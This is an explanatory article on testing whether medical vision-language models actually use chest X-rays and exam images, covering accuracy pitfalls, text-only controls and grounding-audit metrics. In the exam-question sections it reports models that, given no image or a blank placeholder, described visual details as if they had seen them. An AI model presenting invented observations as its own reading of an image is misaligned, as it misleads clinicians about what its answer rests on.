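# Testing whether medical AI uses the image: grounding audits, accuracy and comparisons with radiologists

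## What do accuracy and grounding mean for a medical imaging model?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Some are general-purpose, and others are trained on X-rays and other medical scans. Researchers mostly judge the medical use of these models by accuracy, which is the share of questions about scans that a model answers correctly. They sometimes compare this score with a radiologist's. A high score alone cannot establish that the model used the scans.

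Suppose two models receive the same scan from a patient with pneumonia and the same question, "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?" Both answer "Yes", so both count as correct in an accuracy score. The first model based its answer on a white patch in the lower right lung and would have answered "No" to a clear scan. The second used only the question and would have answered "Yes" to a scan of healthy lungs, an unrelated photograph, or no image at all.

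The question's wording comes from *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked a panel of AI systems this question about pneumonia and a range of other conditions. They then changed the image, kept the question the same, and recorded whether the answer changed as it should. This kind of test is a grounding audit. In the first version of the study, they proposed that grounding audits, rather than accuracy, should decide whether a model is deployed.

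*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) first went online on 16 June 2026 (the June version), and a revised version was online by 1 October 2026. The revised version changes the tests, the comparison with radiologists and several conclusions, and it now presents the audit as something to report alongside accuracy.

### Where the correct answers come from

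A chest radiograph is a chest X-ray, a flat grey picture in which air looks dark and bone or fluid looks light. It is the most common imaging examination in the world. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting scans, writes a short report on it. The abnormalities and devices that the radiologist reports are called findings. Examples include pneumonia, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumothorax (air that has escaped into the space around the lung) and a chest tube.

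To score a model, researchers need a correct answer for every scan. Having radiologists reread thousands of images would be slow and expensive, so researchers usually use software to extract the answers from existing reports. Most of the questions in Lotfinia and colleagues' study are based on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest radiographs and their reports. Its labelling software marks each finding as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. If a report says "no sign of pneumonia", pneumonia should be labelled absent, and if it says "pneumonia cannot be excluded", uncertain.

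So the answer key records a program's interpretation of what a radiologist wrote, and nobody checks it against the image. The revised version discloses that too few patients in the part of MIMIC-CXR it drew on had a label saying that edema (fluid in the lung tissue) was absent, so all 50 "edema absent" cases in that block are scans whose edema label is uncertain. A question can also be narrower than the label used to score it. The software has a general label for fractures, but the question asks about a rib fracture, so a model that correctly answered "No" for a patient with a broken collarbone could be marked wrong.

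To check the labels in the revised version, two radiologists each read 200 scans, and the researchers compared their answers with the labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two readers scored 0.72 and 0.64 against the labels and 0.62 against each other. The labels therefore agree with each radiologist about as well as the radiologists agree with each other, which is respectable for an automatic method. This also means that some of a model's apparent errors are probably errors in the labels, and that a score of 100% would be suspicious.

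A better scan can provide more accurate answers for grading a model. DQBM's *Vision-Language Models Miss Lung Nodules* (2026), a notice from a biomedical department at the University of Zurich, describes a test of six vision-language models on 247 chest radiographs in which the correct answers came from CT. A CT scanner images the chest in cross-section and can show small nodules that are not visible on a flat radiograph. Answers from CT do not depend on what the original radiologist noticed, but they are available only for patients who also had a CT scan.

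### Scoring a hundred scans

Accuracy is the share of answered questions that a model answers correctly. Models sometimes decline to answer, and the revised version leaves non-answers out of its main rates.

Sensitivity is the share of scans with the finding for which the model answers "Yes", and specificity is the share of scans without the finding for which it answers "No". Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two. The base rate is the share of all scans in the set that have the finding.

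A hypothetical test has 100 scans, 80 with pneumonia and 20 without, so the base rate of pneumonia is 80%. One model uses the image and makes some mistakes. Another answers "Yes" every time.

| | Model that uses the image | Model that always answers "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 scans with pneumonia | 64 | 80 |
| Correct on the 20 scans without pneumonia | 16 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
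| Sensitivity | 80% | 100% |
| Specificity | 80% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 50% |

The two models have equal accuracy only because of the base rate of pneumonia in the benchmark. In a clinic where only 10 patients in 100 have pneumonia, the always-"Yes" model would drop to 10% accuracy, while the other would stay at 80% if its sensitivity and specificity carried over to the new patients. How a model reaches a correct answer matters in practice because accuracy that comes from a benchmark's mix of cases is lost when the mix changes.

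Real systems behave like the right-hand column. In the revised version, LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical vision-language model from Microsoft, said "Yes" to every question it answered. On the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, its accuracy was 59.7%, which is the share of the questions it answered where "Yes" was correct. Its balanced accuracy was 50.0%. These questions come in two blocks. In a block of 452, the finding is always present, so a constant "Yes" scores 100%. In the other block, of 1,400, it scores 46.4%.

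A model can also lean towards answering "No". AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays*, a news report on the CT-labelled study, gives sensitivities from under 1% to 27% for the six models, with moderate to excellent specificity. Specificity alone would make such a model look much better than it is, because a system that answers "No" to everything has a specificity of 100% but finds no nodules.

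Balanced accuracy removes the reward for a constant answer. It does not remove every reward for ignoring the scan. Add to the invented test a second set of 100 scans with a question about fractures, where only 20 patients have one. A model that always answers "Yes" to the pneumonia question and "No" to the fracture question gets 80 of the 100 scans with a finding right and 80 of the 100 without. Its balanced accuracy over both sets is 80%, and it has used nothing except the name of the finding. The revised version largely closes this gap in its block of 1,400 questions, which has 50 scans with the finding and 50 without for each of 13 findings. (The remaining 100 questions ask about normal scans.)

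Even a clean balanced accuracy figure summarizes a whole set of answers, so a doctor cannot tell from it whether the "Yes" for the next patient came from the scan. A model that judges 60% of scans perfectly and answers "Yes" to the other 40% whatever they contain has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 60%. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 80%, the same as that of the image-using model in the table.

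### Three questions about one answer

Grounding is a property of an individual answer. An answer is grounded if it depends on the relevant evidence in the image, meaning that the answer would have been different if that evidence had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

It helps to separate three questions about a model's answer: whether it is right, whether it depended on the image, and whether it depended on the right part of the image. A "yes" to one settles little about the others.

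**A model can be right without using the image.** Researchers can produce this case deliberately with a text-only control, a language model that receives the question but no scan. Lotfinia and colleagues used MedGemma-27B-text, a medical model from Google, as their control. It scored 55.3% on the revised version's full set of 2,548 questions, higher than two of the systems that received the radiographs. Its correct answers came from clues in the question, mainly the name of the finding.

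A model can use the image and answer correctly while relying on the wrong part of it. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube to drain the escaped air, so a model could learn to answer "Yes" to the pneumothorax question whenever it detects a tube. Its answers would depend on the image and be right for most treated patients. But it would miss newly arrived patients who don't have a tube yet, and they most need the diagnosis.

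This model can pass a test that only swaps scans between patients. If the replacement scan has neither pneumothorax nor tube, the answer changes to "No", as it should. The revised version matches replacement scans only on the finding in question, so devices, other findings and the direction of the X-ray beam may all differ. Blacking out the area of escaped air while leaving the tube visible would be more informative, because a model that relied on the tube would still answer "Yes".

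**A model's answers can depend on the image without being linked to the finding.** The revised version has an example in Mistral-Small-4-119B, a general-purpose model from the French company Mistral AI. When the researchers swapped in another patient's scan with the opposite label, 15.0% of the model's correct answers changed, compared with 13.6% when the new scan had the same label. The image had some effect on the answers, but whether the finding was present made almost no difference.

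An answer can be **wrong but grounded**. Atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, can produce a pale patch that looks much like pneumonia. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to the pneumonia question because of such a patch, and would answer "No" if the patch were covered. The answer depends on the right part of the image but is still wrong, and a human reader could make the same mistake.

Systems that use the image still make many mistakes. In the revised version, four systems passed the test for using the image: three vision-language models and an image classifier that never receives the question. Their balanced accuracy on the questions that require the radiograph ranged from 57.4% to 66.0%, while giving the same answer every time would score 50%. Some of these mistakes may not be grounded in the strict sense, since a false "Yes" can also come from a tube in the radiograph or a general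 tendency to answer "Yes".

The usual grounding rates are least informative about wrong answers, because they count only answers that were correct on the original scan. The revised version partly makes up for this by also reporting how many answers, right or wrong, change under each swap.

A lucky "Yes" scores higher on accuracy than a grounded mistake. That is reasonable for a single patient, who needs the right diagnosis, but less clearly so when choosing a system. A model that finds the patch but confuses pneumonia with atelectasis might learn to tell them apart with better training, whereas a model that ignores the scan can only answer from the base rate. Still, a grounded model that is wrong too often is no use in a clinic either, so passing a grounding audit could at most be one of several conditions for deployment.

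The "right part of the image" is also easier to define for some findings than for others. A small pneumothorax may occupy a strip along one edge of the lung, and a radiologist can draw a box around it. Edema usually spreads through both lungs, so if a researcher blacks out one side, a model can still correctly answer "Yes" from the other. An audit would then count the unchanged answer as ungrounded, even though it came from real evidence.

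For that reason, a claim that a model is "grounded" is hard to interpret without knowing how it was tested. In *Do Clinical VLMs Need Dense Visual Tokens?*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout studied models that write whole radiology reports, and they also warn that good text does not necessarily imply fine-grained use of the image. They select, remove or randomly sample visual tokens, the numerical pieces into which the model converts an image, before the tokens reach the part that writes the text. This measures how much spatial detail the report requires, but a model that writes much the same report with fewer tokens could still depend entirely on which patient's scan it received.

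## How can a model score well without using the image?

A model that ignores the scan can still use the wording of the question and what it learned in training about which answers tend to follow such wording. How well it scores this way depends on the questions. Lotfinia and colleagues took questions from three sources with very different mixes of right answers, and gave the same questions to models with and without the scan.

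### The questions and the systems

The revised version has 2,548 yes-or-no questions, each about one chest radiograph. They come in three blocks.

The first block has 452 questions from MS-CXR, a dataset in which radiologists drew boxes around the evidence for eight findings. Each question asks about the finding in one of the boxes. The radiologists drew boxes only for findings that were present, so the correct answer is always "Yes".

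The second block is the 1,400 MIMIC-CXR questions. Of these, 100 are about normal scans and ask whether "any acute abnormality" is present, and the answer is always "No". The other 1,300 are split evenly between "Yes" and "No", so the block has 650 "Yes" answers and 750 "No" answers.

The remaining 696 questions use ReXErr, a collection of sentences from radiology reports, many with a deliberately inserted error. The model has to judge whether each sentence accurately describes the scan. In 456 sentences the error concerns the image, such as a wrong location or severity. Another 120 have no error, and the last 120 contain only a typo or a wrong word that sounds like the right one. The answer key counts these last 120 as inaccurate, which is debatable because a misspelled sentence can still describe the scan correctly. It therefore gives "No" as the answer to 576 of the 696 questions.

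The researchers tested eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. In most of the names, the number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Five are vision-language models, including MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B, which their developers trained for medicine. Two are text-only controls. One, MedGemma-27B-text, can process images, but the researchers gave it none. The eighth system is the image classifier, built on RAD-DINO, a program that turns an X-ray into a list of numbers.

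| System | Input | Accuracy on all questions | Balanced accuracy where the image is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Scan and question | 68.8% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Scan and question | 65.0% | 61.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Scan and question | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Scan and question | 47.9% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Scan and question | 46.6% | 48.9% |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question only | 55.3% | 53.0% |
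| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question only | 40.7% | 43.3% |
| RAD-DINO classifier | Scan only | 72.2% | 66.0% |
| Always "Yes" | Nothing | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Always "No" | Nothing | 52.0% | 50.0% |

The classifier cannot judge sentences, so its two scores cover only the 1,852 questions about findings and the 1,400 MIMIC-CXR questions respectively.

### How a text-only model reaches 55.3%

MedGemma-27B-text scored 91.8% on the first block, 46.4% on the second and 46.1% on the third. It behaved almost the same way on the first two blocks, and the difference between those two scores comes from the answer key.

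| Block | Questions | Answered | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-CXR | 452 | 452 | 415 | 91.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 1,400 | 1,400 | 650 | 46.4% |
| ReXErr | 696 | 445 | 205 | 46.1% |
| All | 2,548 | 2,297 | 1,270 | 55.3% |

On the first block, the model answered "Yes" 415 times and "No" 37 times. The block has exactly 37 questions about pneumothorax, and no other combination of findings adds up to that number. This suggests that the model followed a simple rule of answering "No" to pneumothorax and "Yes" to everything else.

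The rule also fits the second block. It would get 600 of the 650 "Yes" questions right, missing the 50 about patients who have a pneumothorax. It would get only 50 of the 750 "No" questions right, those about patients without a pneumothorax. The total is 650 correct answers out of 1,400, or 46.4%. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the test on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a collection of radiographs from Stanford, and the model scored 47.1%, the same as the rule predicts.

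A model that always answers "Yes" would do even better on the first block, scoring 100%. Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate vision-language model overall, scored 4.5 points below the text-only model there. Gemma got a question wrong whenever it missed a finding on a scan, and no question in the block gave credit for recognizing a healthy lung.

The text-only model's 55.3% is also flattering because it leaves out 251 sentence questions that the model declined to answer, sensibly asking for the image instead. If those count as wrong, its accuracy falls to 49.8%, below the 52.0% for always answering "No". Both scores are still higher than those of LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral-Small-4-119B.

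For a fairer comparison, the researchers kept only the 1,976 questions whose correct answer depends on the radiograph, which excluded the MS-CXR block and the misspelled sentences. They compared each system with the text-only model on the questions that both answered. In balanced accuracy, Gemma-4-26B was 10.4 points ahead of the text-only model, Qwen3-VL-32B 7.7 points, MedGemma-1.5-4B 4.6 points and the classifier 16.5 points. The radiograph does help these systems, but by much less than an accuracy of 65% or 69% might suggest.

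The text-only model's balanced accuracy on this subset was 53.0%, slightly above chance, because of the report sentences. When it gave a verdict on a sentence with an image-related error, it rejected the sentence about a third of the time, perhaps because some of the inserted errors made the sentence read oddly. On the MIMIC-CXR questions, which are worded the same for sick and healthy patients, its balanced accuracy was 49.5%.

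The sentence questions also show that a gain in accuracy can be misleading. Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B were each about 29 points more accurate than the text-only model on these questions, but their balanced accuracy was less than one point higher, a difference well within chance. Their accuracy rose mostly because they answered "No" more often, and "No" is the right answer 83% of the time.

### What a constant answer tells a doctor

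Doctors use the likelihood ratio to express how much a test result should change the estimated chance of a disease. For a "Yes", it is the probability of that answer in patients who have the finding, divided by the probability in patients who don't:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

The doctor multiplies the odds before the test by this ratio to get the odds after it.

A model that always answers "Yes" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − 0) = 1. If a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, the odds are 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 1 leaves them unchanged. The doctor therefore learns nothing about the patient from the model's answer, even if the model scored 100% on a benchmark.

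By comparison, a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so a "Yes" raises the odds to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.

Answers that vary between patients can also be worthless. A model that ignores the scan and answers "Yes" at random 70% of the time has a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.7, which is again 1. So does a text-only model that receives the same pneumonia question for every patient. Its answer may be different for pneumothorax, but only because the question names a different finding.

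The systems that do use the scan are still weak by this measure. The classifier had the best balanced accuracy on the questions that need the image, at 66.0%. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 66%, a "Yes" would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 and would raise a 20% chance of pneumonia to about 33%.

### Exam questions with the pictures removed

All of this depends on the question containing nothing about the patient. Medical exam questions usually include the patient's age, symptoms and test results, along with a list of possible answers. A model can infer a good deal from that text, and several research groups have withheld the images to see how much.

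In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) selected 60 questions from an Italian state examination for doctors that they judged to require the image. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%. They tested four models with the real images and with a blank placeholder, and repeated the experiment ten times.

In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 233 questions from the Japanese board examination for radiologists. In the text-only condition, they told the models that there would be no images and that they had to choose an answer anyway. Five of the eight models appear here.

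| Examination | Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| Italian | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% |
| Italian | GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% |
| Italian | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% |
| Japanese | o3 | 72% | 67% |
| Japanese | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 59% |
| Japanese | GPT-4.5 | 67% | 59% |
| Japanese | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55% | 57% |
| Japanese | GPT-4 Turbo | 42% | 44% |

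Most of these models kept most of their score without the images. On the Japanese examination, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 did significantly better with images. On the Italian examination, three of the four models lost between 2.4 and 8.5 points without them.

Felizzi and colleagues report that GPT-4o lost 27.9 points, largely because it refused to answer. They take this drop as the strongest evidence of visual grounding among the four models. The refusals weaken that evidence because refusing, though the right response to a missing scan, doesn't show whether the model uses a scan when it has one. A model that ignored real images but refused to answer whenever the image was blank would have the largest drop.

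A small drop in accuracy when the image is removed is ambiguous too. If the text and the image point to the same diagnosis, a model that reads both will still get the answer right after losing one. On a Japanese question about a brain tumour, o3 correctly described slight contrast enhancement and a small calcification, and reached the right diagnosis. So o3 could read at least some images, even though having them did not significantly improve its total score.

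The models may also have seen the questions before, which neither study could rule out. The Italian results are imprecise because each question is worth 1.7 points.

García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) used newer questions, from the Spanish specialty examinations of January 2026 in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models under various settings on 839 questions, and the best setting scored 94.8%. On questions with an associated image, the odds of a correct answer were about a third of the odds on other questions when the models received the image (odds ratio 0.33) and about a ninth when they did not (0.11). For a model that gets 95% of the other questions right, those ratios would mean roughly 86% with the image and 68% without it. The images seem to matter more here than in the Italian study, but a model could still answer many of the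 image questions correctly without them.

### Are these results out of date?

None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and GPT-4o dates from May 2024. Newer models may well read scans better. On the Japanese examination, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11 points higher with the images than without them, while GPT-4 Turbo scored no higher.

But newer models also get better at answering without the scan. Between GPT-4 Turbo and o3, the number of correct answers on the Japanese examination rose by 71 with images and by 54 without them. The gain without images was about three-quarters as large, so anyone who looked only at the scores with images could easily have mistaken much of the improvement for progress in reading scans.

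*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), a series of stress tests from Microsoft Research, found that leading models could often guess the right answer with key inputs removed, and that slight changes to the prompt could cause errors. *Nature Medicine* published a version in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*.

*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that every model tested kept more than half of its accuracy on every benchmark when the images were removed. On a yes-or-no benchmark with equal numbers of each answer, however, guessing alone would get about 50%, which is at least half of any possible score. A more striking result came from a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on questions and answers without the images. It beat all the leading multimodal systems and human radiologists on chest radiology questions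 that it had not seen in training. Its score probably came from patterns in how the questions and answers were written, since it can't reflect useful skill in radiology. Those patterns will still be in the benchmark when later models are tested on it.

The models often answered without saying that the image was missing. In *MIRAGE*, they described number plates and expiry dates in images they had not been given. Felizzi and colleagues found similar behaviour in medicine. One of their questions included a chest X-ray with round spots caused by heart monitor electrodes. Given a blank placeholder instead of the X-ray, GPT-5-mini still described the spots' regular spacing and superficial position, and chose the right answer. A doctor reading that explanation could reasonably think the model had looked at the X-ray.

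Many studies still don't include a text-only control. In *Enhancing medical education with AI*, Bakhsh and Ageely (2026) gave seven models 60 radiology questions with images and another 60 without, all written for medical students. The models averaged 64.5% on the questions with images and 95.2% on those without. Bakhsh and Ageely acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the 64.5% came from the question text and answer options. One of the seven, DeepSeek-V3.1, is a text-only model, so it could probably use little more than the question and any lettering in the image. It answered 40 of the 60 image questions correctly, as many as ChatGPT-4o.

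### Why removing the image is not enough

A model's score without the scan also depends on how it responds to input that is obviously wrong. In the revised version, Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the radiographs with random noise or a photograph of a cat. When Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B answered questions about findings in these images, they always said "No". Gemma often declined to answer, and 1,562 of the times it was shown the cat, it replied that it could not answer "because there is no chest".

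If a model answers "No" to every question, its accuracy is the share of questions whose answer is "No". Without a usable scan, it would score 0% on the MS-CXR block and about 54% on the MIMIC-CXR block. A researcher who used only the MS-CXR block would conclude that the model depended completely on the image, while one who used a benchmark with few sick patients would conclude that the model hardly needed the image.

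The result can also depend on how the image is removed. With no image, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "Yes" to 30.5% of the questions about findings and kept 64.3% of its correct answers. When noise or the cat replaced the image, it never answered "Yes".

Text-only controls and image removal are good at exposing a weak benchmark because they measure how well someone can score without seeing the scan. To find out whether a particular answer depended on the scan, a researcher has to give the model another real radiograph, so the audit relies on image swaps.

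### Shortcuts inside the image

A model that detects a chest tube instead of a pneumothorax does use the image, but it relies on a feature that happened to appear with the disease in its training data. Researchers call this a shortcut or a spurious correlation. *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical image classifiers, uses the second term.

Medical AI models relied on shortcuts before vision-language models existed. Most earlier models were classifiers, which receive a scan and no question, so any shortcut had to be in the image. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) describes one example. Lotfinia and colleagues cite other work in which classifiers picked up marks left by the scanner, or signs of how staff took the image that were related to how common the disease was.

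The direction of the X-ray beam is another possible shortcut. In an anteroposterior (AP) view, the beam passes from front to back. Hospitals mostly take this view with a portable machine when a patient is acutely ill. Healthier patients more often have a posteroanterior (PA) view, taken from back to front. In the set of 200 scans that Lotfinia and colleagues used to compare the systems with radiologists, 83 of the 100 scans with the finding were AP views, compared with 64 of the 100 without it.

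A system that answered "Yes" to every AP view and "No" to every PA view would get 83 of the first group and 36 of the second right. Its balanced accuracy would be 59.5%, even though it used no information about the lungs. There is no evidence that any of the eight systems followed exactly this rule, but any that received the scan could have used it.

Unlike an answer based only on the name of the finding, this one contains some information about the patient, with a likelihood ratio of 0.83 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.3. But that information comes from how staff choose which patients to X-ray at the bedside. In a ward where staff X-ray everyone at the bedside, the system would answer "Yes" for every patient and the ratio would fall to 1.

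A text-only control can't detect this kind of shortcut, because the shortcut is in the scan. A model that relies on the beam direction or a chest tube will lose accuracy when the image is removed, so it will appear to be well grounded.

### Don't doctors use base rates too?

Radiologists also use what they know about the patient, and they should. A radiologist will think pneumonia more likely in a patient with a fever and a cough than in one who came in for a routine check. Someone could reasonably object that a model which answers from the text is doing what a good doctor does, and that penalizing it makes no sense.

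The objection is partly valid for exam questions. In one Italian case, the text described a 73-year-old man with a growing, rough brown patch on his skin and several similar patches nearby. GPT-4o correctly chose seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, without seeing the pictures. Felizzi and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning from text could be an advantage in a tool that combines several kinds of information, and might help when an image is poor. Using the history is not a fault in a tool meant to suggest a diagnosis from the whole case.

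GPT-4o's explanation also cited small openings and cysts on the surface of the growth, which Felizzi and colleagues list as details in the pictures but not in the text. The diagnosis was a reasonable inference from the history, but the explanation read as if the model had examined the skin.

The objection is much weaker for the Lotfinia questions, which contain no patient history, so the text-only model had no information about symptoms such as fever. It also didn't use base rates sensibly. Someone who knew only how common these findings are would answer "No" to most of the questions. Under the rule that fits the model's answers, it would report an acute abnormality and every one of the findings except pneumothorax, even for a patient with a normal scan.

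A doctor estimates the odds of disease from the base rate and the patient's history, then revises them using the scan. If a model answers from the history and the doctor takes its answer as a reading of the scan, the doctor counts the history twice.

Suppose a patient's history gives a 40% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 2 to 3, and the model answers "Yes" based only on that history. A doctor who believes the answer comes from the scan, with a likelihood ratio of 4, multiplies the odds by 4 to get 8 to 3, or a 73% chance. But the chance is still 40%, because the model's answer adds no information to the history.

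The mistake matters most when the history and the scan point to different diagnoses. Some patients with a fever and a cough have clear lungs, but a model that answers from the history will still say "Yes" to pneumonia. One of the main reasons to take the X-ray is to tell these patients apart from those who have pneumonia.

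## How does a grounding audit work?

In a grounding audit, researchers ask a model the same question several times and change only the image. In the revised version of their study, Lotfinia and colleagues used up to nine inputs per question: the original scan, scans from two other patients, three copies of the original with a black rectangle on them, and three inputs with no radiograph. The audit uses only the model's answers, so a researcher could run it on a commercial model without access to its internal workings.

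### Asking about the original scan

Each system first answers the question with the patient's own scan. The researchers set the language models to always choose the most probable next word, so that random variation between runs would not be mistaken for an effect of swapping the image. They could check the models' consistency on 88 questions that appear twice in the set with the same scan. Gemma-4-26B gave matching answers for 87 of the 88, DeepSeek-R1-7B for 84, and every other system for all of them.

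The main rates include only the questions that a system answered correctly at this step. Some of those answers may be correct by chance, and the later steps are meant to measure how many.

Suppose a model correctly answers "Yes" to the pneumonia question for 100 patients, and a radiologist has drawn a box around the evidence on each scan.

### Swapping in another patient's scan

In the same-label swap, the researchers replace the scan with one from a different patient who has the same label for the finding. In the example, all 100 new scans also show pneumonia. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share of correct answers that stay the same:

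UAR = 100 × (correct answers that stay the same) ÷ (correct answers)

If 80 of the 100 answers are still "Yes", the UAR is 80%.

A text-only model has a UAR of 100% because the swap doesn't change its input. A model that reads every scan perfectly also has a UAR of 100%, because "Yes" is still the right answer for every new scan. Any answer that changes under this swap is wrong. The June version used only this swap and treated a UAR below 100% as a sign that a model reads the image, so it could not have detected that a perfect model reads the image.

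The revised version adds the opposite-label swap, in which the new scan comes from a patient without pneumonia. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share of correct answers that change:

OFR = 100 × (correct answers that change) ÷ (correct answers)

Suppose 55 of the 100 answers change to "No", which is correct for the new scans. The OFR is 55%. That sounds like evidence of image use, but a model that answered at random would also change about half its answers. The swap specificity premium (SSP) therefore subtracts the changes that happened when the label stayed the same:

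SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR) = 55 − (100 − 80) = 35 points

Lotfinia and colleagues also recalculated the rates on questions where both new scans had the same beam direction as the original. A model that relied only on beam direction would never change its answer on those questions, so its SSP would be zero. A positive SSP can still come from another shortcut, such as a chest tube, because chest tubes and the other findings can still differ between the scans.

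*ModaLens* (2026) also scores models against the correct answer for the new image. In one experiment, all 427 swaps changed the correct answer, and accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.7%. It fell by 65.4 points on questions about diagnosing disease and by almost nothing on questions about identifying anatomy. A single rate for a mix of questions can hide such a difference, because a model may recognize the body part in an image and still miss the disease.

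### Why guessing scores zero

SSP equals the Youden index, a standard measure of a diagnostic test. The index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, with both rates written as fractions instead of percentages.

If a model answers n questions correctly, in any mix of "Yes" and "No", the two swaps supply one new scan with the finding and one without it for each question. The model therefore answers n questions about scans with the finding and n about scans without it. Under the same-label swap, it is right exactly when it keeps its answer, which happens n × UAR times. Under the opposite-label swap, it is right exactly when it changes its answer, which happens n × OFR times, so it gives n × (UAR + OFR) correct answers in total.

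The same total is also n × sensitivity for the scans with the finding, plus n × specificity for the scans without it. So UAR + OFR = sensitivity + specificity, and

SSP = OFR − (1 − UAR) = UAR + OFR − 1 = sensitivity + specificity − 1

In the example, the model is right about 80 of the 100 new scans with pneumonia and 55 of the 100 without, and 0.80 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.35. For comparison, here are the results to expect from other models that start with 100 correct "Yes" answers:

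| Model | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the example | 80% | 55% | 35 |
| Reads every scan perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| Always answers "Yes" | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Flips a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Answers "Yes" at random 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 0 |

SSP also has an advantage over balanced accuracy, which can reward a model for answering from the name of the finding alone. Such a model has an SSP of zero because each question comes with one new scan of each kind.

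SSP can still make a model look better than it is, because it leaves out questions the model got wrong at the start. Suppose a model identifies pneumothorax perfectly but guesses at random on fractures, and a test has 100 questions about each, half with the finding and half without. The model gets about 150 right, of which 100 are about pneumothorax, and its SSP on those 150 is about 67. If all 200 questions counted, its SSP would be 50. The revised version also reports accuracy under each swap for all answers, which avoids this problem.

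### Blacking out part of the scan

The swaps change the whole image, so they can't show which part of it the model used. To test this, the researchers put a black rectangle over the radiologist's box. The causal grounding rate (CGR) is the share of correct answers that then change:

CGR = 100 × (correct answers that change when the marked region is hidden) ÷ (correct answers)

If 30 of the 100 answers become "No", the CGR is 30%.

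A low CGR is hard to interpret. Only the 452 MS-CXR questions have boxes, and for 176 of them the radiologists drew two boxes for the same finding on the same scan. The researchers treated each box as a separate case and hid only one at a time. A model that still answers "Yes" may be correctly using the other box, which is still visible.

A high CGR can be misleading because real scans don't have black rectangles in them, so a model may change its answer just because the picture looks strange. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, cites earlier work showing that filling a region with one fixed value can distort this kind of test. For vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, the study recommends making the model skip the hidden patches. Unlike adding a black rectangle, this requires access to the model's internal workings.

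The audit deals with this by blacking out an equal area elsewhere. Irrelevant-mask stability (IS) is the share of correct answers that stay the same:

IS = 100 × (correct answers that stay the same when another region is hidden) ÷ (correct answers)

The June version counted wrong answers here as well. Suppose 92 of the 100 answers stay the same, so the IS is 92%. The other 8 changed although the marked region was still visible. The grounding specificity premium (GSP) subtracts them:

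GSP = CGR − (100 − IS) = 30 − (100 − 92) = 22 points

The June version put the second rectangle in the corner farthest from the box, where there may be little more than a shoulder or empty background. A model could easily keep its answer when that corner is covered and still be sensitive to a rectangle over the lungs. The revised version keeps the corner test and adds a rectangle at the mirror image of the box, usually on the other side of the chest. The added rectangle fitted exactly there in 322 of the 452 cases. The researchers shifted it to avoid the box in another 119 and used the corner in the remaining 11.

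The mirrored rectangle is a fairer control for a finding on one side, such as a small pneumothorax. For edema, it may hide evidence in the other lung, so a model that reads both lungs well could have a GSP near zero.

### Removing the scan

In the last three conditions, the model receives the question alone, a fixed image of random grey noise, or a photograph of a cat. The noise has roughly the same average brightness and contrast as the radiographs.

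The drop in accuracy can reflect a change in how the model answers as well as the loss of information from the scan. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as visually reliant if its prediction changes when the image is removed or made uninformative. But when shown noise instead of a scan, three of the vision-language models said "No" to every question about a finding that they answered. A correct "Yes" on the real scan then always changes and a correct "No" never does, however well or badly the model reads real scans.

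A model could recognize chest X-rays without being able to detect any disease. Suppose it answers "Yes" when asked about any finding on a chest X-ray and "No" for any other picture. On scans from 100 patients with pneumonia, its accuracy would fall from 100% to 0% when noise replaced the scans. That is the best possible result on a removal test, but the model's SSP would be zero.

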